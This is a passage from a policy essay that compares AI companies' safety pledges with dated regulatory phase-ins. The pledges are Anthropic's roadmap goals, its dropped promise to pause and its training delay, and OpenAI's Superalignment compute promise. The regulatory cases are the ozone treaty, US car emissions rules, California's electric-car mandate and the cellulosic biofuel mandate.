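Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps February's description of these goals as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Anthropic can change them at any time, though it intends to avoid weakening a goal merely because it couldn't carry it out. The May postponement probably respects that intention, since Anthropic gave a change of priorities as the reason, but a company that is falling behind can nearly always give that reason.

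None of the goals sets a safety share, which would fix the proportion of labour spent on safety without specifying a result. Each specifies a result, such as a report or a prototype, and the company can use as much or as little labour as that takes. Most of the results Anthropic has delivered probably took little labour from capability research, so its record doesn't show whether it would move 20 or 30 percent of its agents from capability to safety research on a set date.

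Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for the roadmap's safety goals, which they think would be relatively cheap. This would be a step towards a safety share. If Anthropic had committed a minimum number of agent-hours to the alignment goal, it would have had to explain in October what those agents would do next.

The dates may also be too late. Anthropic expected to reach most of its February goals by the time its systems crossed its threshold for automated research, and METR's estimate put it close to that threshold in November 2026. But the monitoring of critical AI development isn't due until January, and the broader security improvements aren't due until July, so the company could meet both dates and still be unprepared when its systems cross the threshold.

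### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

OpenAI's July 2023 pledge is much closer to a safety share because it promised compute. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and said OpenAI would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. The team would lead the work, but OpenAI expected many other teams to contribute.

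The words "to date" fix the amount of compute at its 2023 level. If C(t) is the company's compute t years after the pledge, the promised amount as a share of the total is

s(t) = 0.2 × C(0) / C(t)

If compute doubles every year, the share falls to 10 percent after one year, 5 percent after two and 1.25 percent after four. If compute doubles every six months, as Anthropic's spending on compute recently did, the share falls to 1.25 percent after two years.

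OpenAI also never explained how to calculate the 20 percent over the four-year period, according to one person familiar with the team's work (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each year, or 1 or 2 percent in each of the first three years with most of the compute in the fourth.

Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 1,000 units of computing a year, and its total computing doubled each year after that. The percentages in brackets are shares of the total computing for that year.

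| Year of the pledge | All computing | 20 percent each year | 5 percent each year | Mostly in the last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 50 (5%) | 20 (2%) |
| Second | 2,000 | 200 (10%) | 50 (2.5%) | 20 (1%) |
| Third | 4,000 | 200 (5%) | 50 (1.3%) | 20 (0.5%) |
| Fourth | 8,000 | 200 (2.5%) | 50 (0.6%) | 140 (1.8%) |
| Total | 15,000 | 800 (5.3%) | 200 (1.3%) | 200 (1.3%) |

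A true safety share of 20 percent would have required 3,000 units over the four years, but even the most generous interpretation of the pledge provides only 800. In the first year the interpretations range from 20 units to 200, so even an auditor with full access to the company's records couldn't have told whether OpenAI was on course.

As a company's computing grows, waiting also reduces the share it needs to meet a fixed pledge. On either of the two smaller interpretations, OpenAI could have done nothing for three years and then met the whole pledge with 2.5 percent of its fourth-year computing. That would satisfy the wording, but the researchers would have had no compute during those three years, while the company was building its next systems.

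### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded its roughly ten-month-old Superalignment team in May 2024, after both team leaders had resigned. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between reviews, but according to the same people, leadership routinely refused the team's requests.

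Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances. They also feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, which is a believable reason to withhold their names. Jan Leike, who led the team with the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five sources said the team's problems got worse after Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but one said the team had had them from the start.

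They also said Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to win arguments about the team's compute. So even after a public promise, the team had to bargain for its share every quarter, and the team became weaker when he left.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike. They thanked him, wrote that safety work had to keep rising to match the stakes of each new model, and put more weight on testing models under development. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had moved the team's researchers into its wider research organisation so that they would not work in isolation. That could be a good way to run safety research, but it also makes the pledge harder to check, because the compute no longer goes to one team whose members can count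 it.

In April 2026, Tech Brew summarised an investigation by *The New Yorker*, which reported that the team got only around 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. It is unclear from the summary whether this is a percentage of the 2023 compute or of a later, larger total. Altman told the magazine that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". Neither this remark nor the 2024 replies include a figure for compute.

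The reports agree well enough that the team probably received far less than a fifth. Proving that OpenAI broke the pledge is harder. The four years run until July 2027, and if OpenAI had planned to deliver most of the compute at the end, the team would have received about 1 to 2 percent in its first year, as the later account reports. OpenAI could also argue that other teams' work counted, since it had said they would contribute. It could settle most of this by publishing its own figures.

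### The promise to pause

One of the if-then commitments in Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy was to stop developing and deploying more capable models if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The commitment had no fixed date, and Anthropic never publicly declared that it had to pause.

The promise had an exception. According to Williams and Freund, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, widened the exception by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to make a serious case to the US government for regulation. An outsider therefore couldn't have known whether Anthropic had to pause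 without knowing how capable its models were and how good its own and its rivals' safeguards were.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise. Its main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if one company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but wanted to prepare for it. It also argued that the old rule gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, and that specifying safeguards far in advance was too rigid. It split its old commitments into recommendations for the whole industry and commitments it would keep whatever others did, such as its existing protections against weapons misuse.

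The thresholds changed as well. The old policy's first AI research threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model reached it, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The February version kept only the second, higher threshold, which was two years of progress compressed into one. The July version redefined that threshold. A company can therefore postpone a trigger as easily as a date, by raising the threshold. This is harder to notice than a change from 15 May to 30 September, because people have to compare three technical definitions to see how far the threshold has moved.

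Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is the harshest reply to the new policy. He thinks the old levels were meant to make Anthropic keep its promises even when that became difficult, or admit that it hadn't. He argues that people relied on the promise when they made important decisions, and that nothing in the new policy can stop a release. He writes that a company judging its own "strong argument" for safety can always find one that convinces it. He also worries that Anthropic will no longer maintain the practical ability to pause.

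Williams and Freund were critical of the change at first but became more favourable. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use it as an excuse. They also argue that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

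Both replies are relevant to a calendar schedule. Anthropic's argument about rivals applies equally to a promised safety share, which a company could withdraw for the same reason. But a pause has no fixed end, so the company can't know in advance how much it will lose, whereas the example schedule puts capability research a little over two months behind by January 2028. A company could decide beforehand whether it can accept that delay while its rivals do nothing.

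### A delay that no rule required

Anthropic did accept a delay of similar length in November 2026. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company would delay pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, of its next model from November to January. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was now moving more than 100 others. It had also raised the standards it must meet before training the next generation.

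Amodei called the six-week delay proactive and said no incident had prompted it. He considered it substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The delay doesn't seem to have alarmed investors. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, less than two weeks after they began trading. One day's share price is weak evidence, but it should somewhat reassure a company that expects investors to punish any extra safety work.

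The delay supports Anthropic's claim that it can act without a binding promise. But no outsider could have predicted or demanded it, and the company alone chose its length. In October the critic Nathan Calvin had listed the abandoned commitment to slow or stop among his complaints about Anthropic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions, including an earlier delay to the Mythos model. Those may have been good decisions, but a rival, an employee or a regulator can't tell from them what Anthropic will do next time.

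Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei announced a new rule under which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. An auditor would need only two dates to check whether the company had kept to it, though the wait is much shorter than the nine months the AI Futures Project has in mind for its own limit.

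### Which failures outsiders could see

The record is too small to show whether companies keep dated promises more often than conditional ones, but it gives some idea of how outsiders learn that something has gone wrong.

Outsiders could check Anthropic's roadmap on the company's website, where they could see that one goal had moved by four and a half months and that another had ended after its deadline with some of the work undone. OpenAI's pledge had both a number and a final date, but outsiders could not check it until members of the team resigned and people spoke to a reporter. Outsiders could read that Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause, but before that they could never have shown that it ought to be pausing.

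A date made failure easier to see when the company had also stated what it would finish by then and later published the outcome. OpenAI's pledge had no agreed method of calculation, no interim dates and no published figure, so its end date was no easier to enforce than Anthropic's condition.

A missed date can be public and still attract little attention. The withdrawal of the promise to pause made headlines, while the postponed security project was an entry in a log. A company that quietly delayed one step of a schedule by three months might get very little criticism, even though anyone could look up the change. Under its own policy, Anthropic risks only its reputation when it misses a goal, so a delay that few people notice has almost no consequences for it.

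Whether a company keeps a safety promise may depend more on what it has to give up than on whether the promise has a date. Anthropic mostly met goals to produce reports, build prototypes and run tests. OpenAI's pledge required chips that other teams wanted, and by most accounts it failed within months. The comparison is rough because the two companies differ in many ways and OpenAI was going through a leadership crisis at the time. But a safety share is much more like OpenAI's pledge than Anthropic's goals, so it would probably face the same pressure.

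OpenAI was already deciding each quarter how much compute every team would get, which suggests that a compute promise could be checked quarterly. If the company had promised the Superalignment team 20 percent of each quarter's compute and published how much it received, a shortfall could have come to light in the autumn of 2023, while the team still existed and Sutskever was still there to argue for it.

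## What dated phase-ins in regulation show

Laws and treaties are usually harder to change than a company's own policy, so their history gives some idea of what happens to dates that are hard to move. Governments have often used phase-ins, legal requirements that tighten in steps on dates set in advance. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy ozone, and governments later made its deadlines earlier. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required much cleaner cars, but Congress delayed the deadlines. California's mandate for electric cars and a US mandate for a new kind of biofuel both fell far short of their schedules.

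Four chosen cases can't give a success rate for dated phase-ins. People write more about famous successes and failures than about dull rules that took effect on time. Adding American digital television and the EU AI Act, which both missed their first dates, wouldn't make the sample representative. But the four cases differ enough to suggest why some dates are met and others are missed.

### Ozone dates that moved forward

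Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. The original terms of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) required countries to hold their CFC consumption at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80 percent of that level from July 1993 and to half from July 1998.

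The treaty also required countries to reassess these limits in 1990 and at least every four years afterward, with advice from expert panels. They tightened the schedule at the first review, in London, and agreed to meet again in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule", according to the text in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen* (1992) gives the result of that meeting. The table shows the most a developed country could consume each year, as a percentage of its 1986 level.

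| Year | Agreed in 1987 | Agreed in 1990 | Agreed in 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 100, then 80 from July | 100 | 100 |
| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1998 | 80, then 50 from July | 15 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

From 1993 through 2000, the first schedule would have allowed 5.75 years' worth of consumption at the 1986 rate. The last schedule allowed 1.5 years' worth, apart from exemptions for essential uses. In revising the schedule, governments dropped the modest cut due in July 1993 in exchange for much larger cuts soon afterwards.

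The Montreal Protocol's first deadlines were too late and its first cuts too small. NOAA's *Are there controls on the production of ozone-depleting substances* explains that full compliance with the 1987 and 1990 terms would only have slowed the build-up of ozone-destroying gases. Projections show a long-term fall only under the 1992 terms. Without the reviews that tightened the terms, governments could have met all their 1987 commitments and still failed to stop the build-up.

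The voting rules made it easier to tighten the schedule than to abandon its last step. The cut to half would go ahead unless two-thirds of the countries voting, representing at least two-thirds of all consumption, decided otherwise. Further reductions also needed two-thirds of the votes, but from countries representing only half of consumption, and the decision bound countries that voted against it. The London changes took effect about eight months after the meeting. An AI company could similarly let a simple majority of its board bring a step forward but require a larger majority and an outside evaluator's consent to postpone one.

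NOAA attributes the tighter limits to stronger scientific evidence and the growing supply of substitutes. Some substitutes also damaged the ozone layer, but 88 to 98 percent less than the same amount of a common CFC. The trade journal Chemical Week reported in *Copenhagen delegates advance phaseout of ozone depleters* that the 1992 dates brought the treaty into line with plans the United States and Europe had already announced that year. The treaty may therefore have formalized some decisions that governments would have made anyway.

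The treaty also dealt with two problems that a shared date for AI companies would raise. To discourage countries from staying out, it required members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year. It let developing countries with low consumption delay each step by ten years, so they didn't have to keep pace with the countries that used most of the chemicals.

Governments were less successful in deciding what to count. They exempted chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, assuming that only 0.5 percent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) challenges that assumption. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), the paper estimates that this use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, that about 3.6 percent of the chemicals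 now escape, and that the emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years. An AI company that leaves a small category of research out of its total takes a similar risk, because the category may grow.

Human emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals fell by almost 80 percent between 1987 and 2022, according to NOAA. Applying the limits to production and consumption, which governments could control, probably helped. The size of the ozone hole varies with the weather. According to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum*, the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring because of an unusually strong polar vortex. If the limits had depended on the size of the hole, they could have tightened in a cold year and relaxed in a warm one, regardless of how much factories produced.

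### Cars that were late and catalysts that weren't

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required cars of the 1975 model year to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than 1970 cars. It also required a 90 percent cut in nitrogen oxide emissions by the 1976 model year. According to MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, lawmakers recognised that the technology didn't yet exist, but most thought only a deadline would make carmakers develop it. MECA represents companies that make emission controls, so it has an incentive to favour this account.

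The carmakers called the standards technically impossible. The law let the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend them for one year, and five manufacturers asked him to. After a federal appeals court sent the case back to him, he granted the extra year in the EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973), and Congress granted another in 1974, as EBSCO's *Automakers Introduce the Catalytic Converter* recounts.

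In 1977 Congress changed the dates again. The EPA's *Milestones in Auto Emissions Control* (1994) lists the new deadlines as 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide. Congress moved the nitrogen oxides deadline to 1981 and relaxed the limit from 0.4 to 1 gram per mile. New cars first met the amended standards in 1981. Regulators brought back the 0.4-gram limit starting with 1994 models, 18 years after the original date.

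The law failed to hold carmakers to its dates, but the postponements came with interim standards. Carmakers met those standards by fitting catalytic converters to 1975 models, in the year of the original deadline. According to a 1975 account in the Congressional Record, the converters achieved 83 percent of the final goal. If that means 83 percent of a 90 percent cut, emissions had fallen by about three-quarters. It's impossible to know what a more realistic deadline would have achieved, but carmakers would have had much less reason to install converters in 1975 if the law had given them until 1981.

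By then the carmakers' argument had also changed. The same account reports that research by the EPA and the National Academy of Sciences left little doubt that they could meet the full standards, and they now argued mainly that slightly cleaner air in 1977 wasn't worth the cost. An AI company that wants to postpone an increase in its safety share might likewise say that its safety teams can't use more agents, when the real reason is that its capability teams want them. An independent study of how much labour the safety teams could use would help to show whether the company's claim was true.

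Interim standards are a good model for a company that really needs more time. If it can't raise its safety share from 15 to 20 percent on 1 July 2027, it could go to 18 percent that day and add the other 2 points by October. It would then have to defend delaying 2 points instead of 5, and its safety teams would still get most of the extra labour on time.

### California drops the early steps

In 1990 the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air-quality regulator, required large carmakers to sell cars that produced no exhaust, which at the time effectively meant battery-electric cars. These cars had to make up 2 percent of sales from 1998, 5 percent from 2001 and 10 percent from 2003, according to Davis Vanguard's *The Mandate Might Be Cancelled, but Net Zero Lives On* (2026).

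In March 1996, CARB suspended the requirements for 1998 to 2002 but kept the 10 percent requirement for 2003. CARB's *Consumer Driven Electric Vehicle Introduction Adopted by ARB* promised that California, which had about 1,200 electric vehicles at the time, would still have more than 800,000 by 2010. The Los Angeles Times' *1990 Vote Was the Spark That Drove Electric Cars* reported intense pressure from the car industry and doubts at CARB that people would buy expensive cars with a short range.

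CARB kept the most ambitious number in the schedule but made it harder to reach, because carmakers no longer had to build up their sales over the five years before 2003. CARB gave them more flexibility in 1998. In 2000 it upheld the mandate but ordered a review because of concerns about supply, demand and cost, according to CARB's *ARB Maintains Drive to Zero-Emissions*. By October 2001 it had cut the requirement for 2003 to 2 percent of sales, according to WardsAuto's *California eases electric vehicle mandate, but not enough for automakers* (2001). In March 2003 it proposed letting carmakers sell more hybrid and hydrogen vehicles instead. Automotive Fleet's *California Drops Electric Car Requirements* (2003) described this as the end of the requirement to sell electric cars.

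A company could make the same mistake with its safety share. Suppose it cancels the 15, 20 and 25 percent steps of the example schedule but keeps the 30 percent step for January 2028. Its safety teams would then have to go from 40 units of labour to 120 in a day. The managers who cancelled the early steps would have a good argument for cancelling the last one too, because nobody would be ready for it.

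The mandate's dates were too early for the battery technology. Legal Planet's *California's Electric Car Culture* (2024) concludes that the technology advanced more slowly than regulators had expected, though the mandate may have prompted General Motors to develop its EV1 electric car. General Motors launched the EV1 in 1996, when it no longer had to sell any electric cars by 1998. The mandate may therefore have achieved something even after CARB weakened it, but the result fell far short of the original target of one car in ten.

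California tried again once batteries had improved. In 2022 CARB adopted a schedule that starts at 35 percent of new sales for 2026 models and reaches 100 percent in 2035. CARB had backed down from its own dates in the 1990s, but it wanted to keep these. In June 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked the federal permission that California needed to enforce the schedule, and California sued.

### Fuel that nobody was making

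In 2007 Congress required fuel companies to use growing amounts of cellulosic biofuel, made from materials such as crop stalks and wood. The schedule in the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* starts at 100 million gallons in 2010 and rises to 3 billion in 2015, 10.5 billion in 2020 and 16 billion in 2022. To meet that schedule, companies would have to build almost the whole industry.

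By 30 November each year, the EPA had to decide whether producers could supply the volume required for the next year, and lower the requirement if they couldn't. The Congressional Research Service (2015) gives the early cuts in gallons of ethanol equivalent.

| Year | Volume in the 2007 law | Volume after the EPA's cut | Percentage left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 million | 6.5 million | 6.5% |
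| 2011 | 250 million | 6.0 million | 2.4% |
| 2012 | 500 million | 10.45 million | 2.1% |
| 2013 | 1 billion | 810,185 | 0.08% |

Production missed even the reduced volumes for 2010 to 2012, according to another Congressional Research Service report (2015). When the EPA lowers the volume for a year, it must sell credits that companies can buy instead of using the fuel. The EPA lists a credit price for every year from 2010 to 2022, which implies that it lowered the volume every year. So by the end of the schedule, the dates had been too early for 13 years in a row, and the volumes may never have been realistic.

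The yearly steps didn't help because each was set as if the previous one had created an industry. The yearly reviews didn't help either, because they mostly reduced the requirement to whatever the EPA thought producers could supply. A company that set its safety share each year according to how much labour its safety teams thought they could use would have the same problem. The teams would have little reason to expand, and their small size would then justify another low share.

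Unlike the fuel companies, which couldn't use fuel that didn't exist, a company with 400 units of automated research labour can always assign 120 of them to safety, but it may lack useful work for those agents to do. The biofuel credits suggest a remedy. If a company's safety teams can't use all the labour it has promised them, it could give the rest to outside safety researchers, much as the AI Futures Project would let companies donate compute to nonprofits. Leaving its safety teams unprepared would then free no labour for capability research.

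Whether companies use such an exception depends partly on its price. A credit fell from $1.56 a gallon in 2010 to 42 cents in 2013, while the amount of fuel the law called for rose tenfold. A company that could pay a small fixed fee instead of meeting a safety share would probably do so, since its agents become more valuable to capability research every year. If it had to hand over the labour itself, it would give up more as that labour became more valuable.

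### Why some dates held

The table compares the four phase-ins on the features that seem most likely to have kept their dates in place.

| Phase-in | Interim steps | Did reviews tighten it? | Who enforced it | Were substitutes available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes, in 1990 and 1992 | National governments, with trade bans against non-members | Increasingly |
| Clean Air Act | Added when the dates slipped | No, they delayed it | EPA | Partly in 1975, more fully by 1981 |
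| California's electric cars | Yes, until 1996 | No, they loosened it | CARB | No, batteries were too expensive and limited |
| Cellulosic biofuel | Yes, every year | No, they cut the volumes | EPA | No |

The Montreal Protocol was not the only phase-in with some of the four features. All four phase-ins had an outside enforcer, and the two least successful had interim steps from the start. Interim steps and enforcement may be necessary, but they clearly weren't enough to make a phase-in succeed.

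The availability of substitutes fits the outcomes best. Governments could ban CFCs because factories increasingly had substitutes. Carmakers could meet the interim standards once they had catalytic converters, but nobody had a cheap long-range battery in 1998 or a large supply of cellulosic fuel in 2010. Substitutes also help explain why the reviews had different results. The Montreal reviewers could tighten the limits partly because industry was ready, while CARB and the EPA repeatedly found that it wasn't.

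One weakness of this explanation is that a strict date can itself cause companies to develop a substitute, as the Clean Air Act seems to have done. The availability of substitutes may therefore partly result from dates that people believed. Four cases are too few to reliably separate the effect of available substitutes from the effect of believable dates. It also isn't clear that carmakers believed the 1975 date more than the 1998 one.

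For a safety share, the nearest equivalent to a substitute is a supply of good safety projects that agents can do. A company must also be able to give up some capability research without serious harm to its business. The example schedule looks feasible on both counts, at least at first and if total labour keeps growing. A plan that cut capability research to 5 percent of all compute on a fixed date would be much more like requiring electric cars in 1998.

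The formula for the best date favours acting early when being late is much worse than being early, but in three of the four cases, regulators postponed or weakened requirements that industry wasn't ready to meet. An early date for the safety share is therefore more likely to hold if the first step is small enough for the existing safety teams to handle. The company can then set later dates for the steps that need new staff, tests and project proposals, and start preparing for them immediately.

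### When progress outruns the reviews

The pace of the Montreal reviews would be far too slow for AI research. Governments took five years to agree on terms that would make ozone-destroying gases decline. Countries had up to nine months after the end of each year to report their data. The expert reviews continue, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) is due in full at the end of the year.

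If the length of task that AI systems can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow fourfold in the eight months that the London changes took to come into effect, and more than 4,000-fold over a four-year review cycle. These figures are not forecasts, since the trend may well slow.

A company can review its schedule more often than a group of governments can. With quarterly reviews, task length would grow by about 70 percent between reviews. But METR's investigation at Anthropic took 11 weeks, so a thorough review would finish just as the next one was due. Quick reviews of a few simple measurements are more practical. The company should probably be able to use them to bring a step forward but not to postpone it, because a mistaken delay is likely to do more harm than a mistaken increase.

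The harm from raising the safety share too late may also be harder to undo than the harm from late environmental rules. The first ozone limits were too weak, but governments had time to correct them. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic and by 2040 over most of the world. Decades of extra ultraviolet light are a serious harm, but the ozone layer is recovering. Similarly, people who postponed cleaner cars could still clean up the exhaust later.

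A company that lost control of its AI systems might not get another chance, so the Montreal method of starting with modest limits and tightening them as the evidence improved would risk the evidence arriving too late. A safer approach is to schedule steps that would be adequate even if nobody ever moved them to earlier dates. That makes the first version harder to adopt, because the company has to give up more before the evidence is in.

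This will not persuade someone who thinks that loss of control is very unlikely or that people could recover from it. They will see AI as closer to car exhaust, where several years of delay did limited and temporary damage. On that view, a modest schedule with frequent reviews is reasonable.

### A company that answers to itself

The carmakers had to apply to the EPA for one extra year, and they got it in 1973 only after hearings and a court case. An AI company that sets its own safety share can delay an increase by a year without asking anyone. The outside enforcers in these cases often allowed delays, so having one is only a limited safeguard. But they made the carmakers state their reasons in public, and the first delays were short.

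CARB's position was the closest to a company's, because its board could change its own rule by a vote. The board did so repeatedly, under pressure from the businesses that had to comply. In an AI company, the people under pressure to delay would also be the ones hearing the complaints and voting on the delay.

CARB's 1996 agreements offer one partial solution. When CARB suspended the early requirements, it directed its staff to sign binding contracts with the seven largest carmakers it regulated. Together, the carmakers would put up to 3,750 advanced electric vehicles on the road, starting in 1998. If a carmaker broke its contract, it could owe heavy damages, and CARB could bring back the 2 percent requirement. The carmakers also agreed to sell cleaner conventional cars nationwide three years before federal rules would have required them.

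An AI company could sign a similar contract with a government agency or a nonprofit that funds safety research. For example, suppose it promised a 30 percent safety share for January 2028 but reached only 25 percent. With 400 units of labour, it would be 20 units short. The contract could require it to give 30 units of compute to outside safety researchers, so that it would give up more by falling short than by keeping its promise. An independent auditor would still have to measure the share, and outside researchers without access to the company's newest models couldn't fully replace its own teams.

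The other party would also need a reason to enforce the contract. A nonprofit that depends on the company for funding or access to models might quietly agree to a delay. A government agency would be more independent, but it might also agree to a delay, as CARB did. The contract could reduce this risk by letting any of several parties enforce it, so that the company would have to persuade all of them.

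Rival companies could also enforce the dates on each other, as members of the Montreal Protocol did with their trade bans. Each company has a strong interest in catching a competitor that diverts agents back to capability research. But companies can't stop customers from buying a rival's models, and competition law may limit what they can agree on. A government could add a penalty by buying AI services only from companies that publish an audited safety share on each date. That would matter most to companies with large public contracts, and very little to those that sell mainly to consumers or abroad.
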